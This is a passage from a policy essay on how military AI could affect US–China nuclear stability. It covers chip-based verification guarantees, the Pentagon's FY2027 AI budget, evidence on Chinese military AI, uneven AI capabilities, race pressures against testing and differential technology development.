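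One successful attack might not be enough for China to catch up. Pimpale's earlier essay puts the American lead at about seven months. If each attack delayed the American project by a hypothetical two months, China would need four to close the gap. Each attack would give the United States a chance to trace it and retaliate, and a reason to move its research somewhere harder to find.

### Assurances built into chips

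A country could ask for proof that a rival was not using AI to undermine the country's nuclear deterrent, instead of threatening to destroy the rival's AI. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes adding a tamper-resistant processor to powerful AI chips. The processor could prove certain facts about what the chip had computed without revealing the data, and could block calculations that broke agreed rules.

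Rivals would have to trust the processor itself. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two blocs could each make a processor for the device, which could lock itself if the two processors gave different results. Inspectors could also take apart one in every 1,000 finished devices. If someone had slipped in 1,000 altered devices, the inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one. With 5,000 altered devices, the chance would rise above 99 per cent.

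Deciding what to promise is a harder problem. Under a "sovereignty guarantee", a country could keep its lead in AI but would promise not to develop anything that threatened other countries' deterrents. Governments could name some dangerous technologies in advance, such as advanced missile defences, and restrict them without special chips, as the ABM Treaty did. But the 1972 agreements did not limit MIRVs, and the superpowers raced to build them. AI might invent many more weapons that no treaty names. To rule these out, inspectors would have to monitor a country's whole research effort. Aarne and Petrie think this might become possible if AI systems running on the special chips did most of the research, but it would still be very intrusive.

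A "balance-of-power guarantee" would limit one side's lead in AI. Countries could cap the computing power used to train a model, share their best models, or give each bloc the ability to switch off much of the other's AI. Caps would be easier to check than a promise about weapons, though researchers could still find ways to do more with the same computing power. Aarne and Petrie describe the mutual off switch as a less explosive version of deterrence by sabotage. But if armed forces depended on chips that a rival could switch off, a country could cripple its rival's defences at the start of a crisis, which would give each side a reason to use the switch first.

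The two kinds of guarantee appeal to different countries. A leading country would much prefer to keep its lead and promise not to misuse it. A lagging country has reason to demand limits early, because it may be too weak to demand anything by the time an unforeseen weapon appears. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that governments may find it easier to agree on AI in nuclear matters than on other questions about AI or nuclear weapons. Perry World House has started a project to find measures that both Beijing and Washington might accept.

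Pimpale thinks a leader would have no incentive to sign a treaty that benefited only its lagging rival, but the preventive-war model suggests that it might. A leader that gained 0.10 of bargaining power over ten years, instead of all at once, would end up just as strong and give its rival less reason to attack. But it would need to be confident that the rival would not use those ten years to overtake it.

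## Which military uses of AI the United States and China advance first

Competition between the United States and China raises their total spending on military AI and changes what they buy. A government that fears falling behind favours systems it can deploy soon or show to a rival, and its purchases give the rival new capabilities to counter.

### What the Pentagon wants to buy

In the Pentagon's AI strategy of 9 January (Department of War, 2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth calls military AI a race in which "speed wins" and sets up seven lead projects. Three cover simulated battles, tactics for AI-enabled weapons, and AI agents that help plan campaigns and strikes. A fourth would turn intelligence about enemy technology into new weapons within hours instead of years. A fifth, which the strategy describes only vaguely, concerns deterrence. The last two would give leading commercial models to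 three million staff and automate office work. No project is devoted to testing or to communicating with rivals, although the simulations could help with testing.

In April the Pentagon asked Congress for $1.45 trillion for fiscal year 2027. Of this, $350 billion depends on a reconciliation bill, a budget bill that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. Most figures in the table come from the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026). The amount for space tracking and the split for Golden Dome come from MeriTalk's *From Golden Dome to Drones*.

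| Use | Requested | Part that depends on reconciliation |
|---|---|---|
| AI and command networks | $58.5 billion | $46.0 billion |
| Maven and a related targeting network (included above) | $2.3 billion | No figure |
| Autonomous and remotely operated systems | $54.0 billion | $39.2 billion |
| Defence against drones and other uncrewed systems | $20.6 billion | $14.4 billion |
| Cyber operations and security | $20.5 billion | No figure |
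| Golden Dome | $17.9 billion | About $17 billion |
| Research on tracking moving targets from space | Just over $1 billion | No figure |
| Testing AI | No separate figure in the AI breakdown | No figure |

It is hard to tell from these amounts what the AI will do. Most of the AI request would pay for secure data centres and supercomputers, which the Pentagon calls its AI Arsenal. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* puts that programme at $29.5 billion instead of $46 billion, perhaps because the larger sum covers several years. The same computers could analyse sonar recordings, plan air strikes or process payroll. The money for autonomous systems also buys airframes and factories. MeriTalk counts only $11.3 billion for cyber, and neither this total nor the larger one separates attack from defence. Money for finding submarines is spread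 across ships, aircraft and sensors, and the strategy's classified annexes cover projects that the public cannot see.

Some spending that looks conventional could also affect nuclear forces. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), two researchers at an American national laboratory, point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that the Pentagon's 2022 plan for linking sensors and commanders across the services included nuclear command and control. The $58.5 billion request covers the successor to that network, so it could increase the entanglement of conventional and nuclear systems.

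Congress may not fund most of the increase the Pentagon wants for its autonomous warfare group, from $225.9 million in 2026 to $54.6 billion in 2027. All but $1 billion of the 2027 money depends on a reconciliation bill, according to *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (Breaking Defense, 2026). By June, Senate appropriators doubted that another such bill would pass (Novelly, *‘A terrible risk’*, 2026).

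The November draft summarised in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* would give the group an extra $3 billion from the ordinary budget, a small fraction of the request but 13 times what the group received in 2026. The draft also includes $9.4 billion for Golden Dome work that the Pentagon had hoped to fund through reconciliation. *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026) describes this as a deep cut.

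Approved money can take a long time to reach the armed forces. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee complains that almost a year after Congress approved the previous reconciliation money, the Pentagon had committed only half of it.

### What outsiders know about China

China publishes no comparable breakdown, so analysts study contracts, military journals and parades. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy of Georgetown University examined 343 public Chinese military contracts for AI equipment from 2020. About a third were for autonomous vehicles, and others were for intelligence analysis, predictive maintenance, electronic warfare and target recognition. The researchers estimated that the Chinese armed forces spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. That estimate is too old to compare with the American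 request for 2027, and it leaves out secret contracts.

A later Georgetown study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), covered 2,857 contract awards from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies and research institutes were prominent among the winners, but private companies and civilian universities also won contracts. China, like the United States, therefore draws on civilian AI for military work.

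In its 2019 defence white paper, the Chinese government wrote that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon. Chinese military writers often describe modern war as a contest between systems, won by disabling the sensors and networks that hold the enemy's forces together. That approach favours AI for reconnaissance, network attack and fast targeting. It would be dangerous in a war with the United States, because some of the American sensors and networks it would target serve nuclear forces.

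China's military parades show what it wants others to see. At a parade in September 2025, it displayed two very large underwater drones, the HSU100 and the AJX002. Bruce Jones of Brookings told O'Connor that outsiders had no real way to know whether such drones were operational or misdirection. In November 2026, the Chinese navy said its new assault ship *Sichuan* had launched and recovered a stealthy aerial drone for the first time, which is somewhat better evidence of a working system.

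Both countries clearly give high priority to autonomous vehicles and intelligence analysis. There is too little public evidence to rank China's other priorities, and almost none on how much China spends on testing.

### Why some uses improve faster

The table compares six military uses of AI by the conditions that help or slow them. The entries are rough judgements based on the earlier cases.

| Use | Can developers check the answers? | Help from commercial AI | Training data | New hardware |
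|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network attack | Yes, quickly | A lot | Plentiful | Little |
| Picking targets from images | Usually | A lot | Plentiful for common targets | Little if satellites are in place |
| Small attack drones | Yes | A lot | Growing, from combat in Ukraine | Cheap and quick to build |
| Finding submarines | Often not | A little | Scarce for a rival's newest boats | Slow and expensive |
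| Missile defence | Only in occasional tests | A little | Mostly under the attacker's control | Very slow and expensive |
| Nuclear warning | For false alarms, but not real attacks | A little | None from real attacks | Satellites and radars |

AI improves fastest at tasks whose answers a computer can check. A hacking program either gets into a test network or fails, so developers can run it many thousands of times and reward the successes. Pruet and colleagues note that recent progress has favoured problems with a clear right answer, as in mathematics and science. By contrast, a sonar operator who hears a faint sound and then loses it may never learn whether it was a submarine.

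Commercial investment helps some military uses of AI much more than others. Pruet and colleagues cite an estimate that private AI investment in the United States exceeded $100 billion in 2024. The Pentagon expected to spend about $140 billion on research, development and testing of all kinds in 2025. Companies pay for models that write code, read documents and recognise everyday objects, and armed forces can adapt these models for hacking, staff work and image analysis. Civilian demand is much lower for software that can distinguish a warhead from a decoy balloon in space.

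Hegseth's strategy says that no other military can replicate America's two decades of operational data. The data gives the United States an advantage in analysing drone video, but operations in Iraq and Afghanistan produced no recordings of Chinese missile submarines on patrol. China has less combat data because it has not fought a major war since 1979. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Bresnick reviewed 59 articles by Chinese defence experts and found that many of the experts worried about poor data, unreliable AI and inadequate testing. Neither country has data from a real nuclear missile attack.

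Military hardware can take much longer to field than AI models. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, found that the US Navy's Orca underwater drone was at least three years late, and by July 2026 the delay had grown to about five years. O'Connor puts another American drone, the Manta Ray, about a decade from service. Hegseth wants the Pentagon to deploy new AI models within 30 days of their public release.

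Rivals can also counter or copy what they see. A simple formula, counted from the start of the attacker's programme, shows why this matters:

**years exposed = years until the defender notices + years it then needs to respond − years the attacker needs to deploy**

Suppose an attacker needs eight years to build a network of seabed sensors. The defender notices the work after one year and takes five more to respond, so it is ready two years before the network is finished. Now suppose the attacker writes software that finds missile launchers in satellite images it already collects. It deploys the software six months after starting work. The defender learns of the software three years after that work began and needs another year to build decoys, so its launchers are exposed for three and a half years.

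The numbers are invented, and a slow, visible project can still be dangerous if the defender cannot afford to counter it.

### Whether AI abilities rise together

If AI improved equally at everything, uneven progress would come mostly from differences in hardware and money. There is some evidence of equal improvement, because the leading models' abilities have so far tended to rise together. Pruet and colleagues infer that if this continues, the first developer to reach one important threshold will be the first to reach many.

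However, abilities can rise together while the gap between them grows. If a model's success rate rises from 20 to 80 per cent at hacking but only from 5 to 10 per cent at recognising submarines, the gap grows from 15 percentage points to 70. The observed pattern also covers mainly abilities that AI companies measure, which do not usually include sonar.

Google researchers published evidence of one such gap on 24 November 2026. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, drawn from questions that some model had previously got wrong. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual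 perception than with questions about text.

Chance alone could produce a drop of about this size over a few tries. If a model were right 97 per cent of the time and each try were independent, it would get five in a row right only 86 per cent of the time. An officer who relied on AI to check hundreds of images a day would therefore need to know how consistent it was, as well as its best score.

The exam is only indirect evidence about military sensors. It tested general-purpose models, whereas a navy can train a small program only to classify sonar recordings. Its questions came from past failures, so the error rates may be higher than in ordinary use. But performance could be worse in war, because an enemy would try to deceive the models with decoys or camouflage, and nobody tried to deceive them in the exam.

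The results still weaken the argument that a model that reasons very well must also perceive well. They suggest a milder form of the "spiky" AI that Pruet and colleagues describe, in which AI is better at hacking and planning than at interpreting sensor data. Specialised training could narrow the gap, but only where armed forces have enough good data.

### Why testing falls behind

A race can lead two sensible governments to skip tests that both would prefer to run. Suppose a country gains 8 by deploying a new system before its rival, and loses 8 if the rival deploys first. Skipping tests saves a year but brings an expected loss of 5 from accidents. The table shows the country's expected payoffs.

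| | Rival tests | Rival skips tests |
|---|---|---|
| Country tests | 0 | −8 |
| Country skips tests | 3 | −5 |

The country does better by skipping tests, whatever its rival does. But if both skip them, both end up with −5, when both would have got 0 by testing. If the expected loss from accidents were 9, testing would be the better choice in every case.

Some accidents, such as a false warning of nuclear attack, would harm the rival as well. If each untested system also lowered the rival's payoff by 5, two countries that skipped tests would each end up with −10, but neither would have any more reason to test.

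In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model a similar contest between AI developers and find that knowing more about each other's progress can make them take more risks, so transparency does not always make a rivalry safer.

In his strategy, Hegseth treats military AI as a race and tells the Pentagon to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. He lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" and lets a board that meets monthly waive requirements not set by law. Project leaders must report how fast they deploy, and future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and how much it helps their missions. A system with a rare but catastrophic fault could do well on all of these measures. Hegseth had already ordered deep staff cuts at the Pentagon's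 independent weapons-testing office in May 2025.

The 30-day target would make rare faults especially hard to find. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, testers can be about 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below 3/n. At ten realistic tests a day, testers could run 300 tests in 30 days, enough to rule out only failure rates above about 1 per cent. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 tests, or more than eight years at the same pace. Simulation could provide far more tests, but they would be only as good as the simulated sensors and enemies. A new model might also have new faults, so testers would have to repeat some of the tests.

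In June President Trump gave more attention to testing AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders agencies to adopt AI faster, but also to develop standard test methods, plan an AI test range and prioritise research on making AI reliable and controllable. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the memorandum as a decisive shift towards speed, while the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* argues that it requires both speed and safeguards.

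Funding will help show which interpretation is right. In July, Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, found that the White House's $87.6 billion emergency request included no dedicated money for the AI software needed to carry out the June orders. The Pentagon buys most such software from the accounts that also fund training and maintenance, and the Iran war had drained those accounts. Lackey has a commercial interest here because his company sells AI planning software to the military. But if popular software has to compete with flying hours for money, test ranges will probably struggle to get funding too.

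Testing can speed adoption as well as slow it. Officers are more likely to use a system they trust, and in its budget overview the Pentagon promises resources to test autonomous systems in order to "expedite delivery". So even a government in a hurry has reason to test for common faults. It has less reason to test for faults that would appear only in a nuclear crisis.

### How one side's gain redirects the other's spending

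The mix of American budget requests for autonomous systems and defence against drones is changing. For 2026 the Pentagon sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for defence against drones, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). If the categories match those for 2027, the request for autonomous systems has grown fourfold and that for defence against drones more than sixfold. An official told DefenseScoop that drone technology was changing within weeks. The Senate draft also includes $500 million for passive defences against drones, which can protect aircraft without shooting anything down.

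A tighter budget might speed up the Pentagon's shift from conventional to autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the department might buy fewer expensive conventional weapons to keep buying cheap autonomous ones if Congress did not pass the reconciliation bill (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*).

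The effect on nuclear stability depends on how the other side responds. If American software gets better at finding mobile launchers, China could buy decoys, or it could build more warheads or adopt launch on warning, which would alarm the United States. It may choose whatever it can deploy soonest, even if a slower response would be safer for both countries. Limits on a single weapon can also shift spending elsewhere, as they did in the United States and the Soviet Union after 1972.

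### Developing protective technologies first

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002 that societies try to influence the order in which technologies arrive, by slowing dangerous ones and speeding up those that reduce the danger. He called this differential technological development. *Differential Technology Development* (Sandbrink et al., 2022) describes three kinds of technology worth advancing, which make another technology safer, defend against it, or can replace it.

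For nuclear weapons, developing protection earlier could mean fixing flaws in command networks before AI models good enough to exploit them become widely available, and improving decoys before a rival gets better at finding missile launchers. Both countries could do this without agreeing on a final limit for every weapon.

Many technologies are hard to classify as protective or dangerous, however.

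| Technology | How it can protect retaliation | How it can threaten a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Quieter submarines | Missile submarines are harder to find | Attack submarines can trail a rival's boats without being heard |
| AI that finds software flaws | Engineers can secure their own command networks | Hackers can break into a rival's |
| Missile defence | Interceptors can protect missile bases | A national shield can stop missiles that survived a first strike |
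| Better satellites | Leaders can recognise a false alarm | Attackers can track mobile launchers |
| Decoys | Launchers can hide among them | An attacker can conceal preparations for war |

The better test is therefore whether a particular use of a technology helps a country's own forces survive without making the rival's retaliation less certain, not whether the technology is "defensive." Repairing a command network passes this test, while a national missile shield may fail it. Satellites could pass or fail depending on where they are pointed and what software processes their data, which a rival would have trouble checking.

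A rival may also refuse to cooperate, which weakens the case for restraint more than the case for protective work. Suppose a country has 100 single-warhead launchers and its rival can destroy half of them, leaving 50. If better tracking lets the rival destroy 80 per cent, only 20 survive. Decoys that cut that share to 40 per cent would raise the number of survivors to 60. The country benefits from the decoys even if its rival keeps trying to find the launchers.

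A country would find it harder to justify slowing its own search for its rival's launchers. The rival might feel safer and keep its missiles on lower alert, which would benefit both sides. But the rival might not notice the restraint, or not believe it, and continue its own search. American supporters of damage limitation would also object.

Another problem for the proposal is that slowing AI hacking would also require slowing AI coding, a profitable civilian technology. A government could more easily arrange for the people who secure important networks to get new models before the public. Their advantage would last only if they also installed security fixes in time.

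Technology for checking whether rivals keep their promises would be among the most useful to develop early. Fujimoto and Benz recall that inspectors under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles used neutron detectors to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from outside. No comparable instrument can show what a military AI model will do. Researchers can examine a neural network's internal workings, but their methods are not yet reliable enough to settle a dispute between rivals.

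Fujimoto and Benz concede that it may be too early for formal limits on military AI, partly because governments are still working out what they want from it. In the meantime, they favour confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits. The United States and China could start by describing how they test AI used for missile warning. Such talks would cost very little, so their absence from the Pentagon's AI budget is weak evidence of neglect. But each government would have to be confident that the other could not use the information to fool its sensors.
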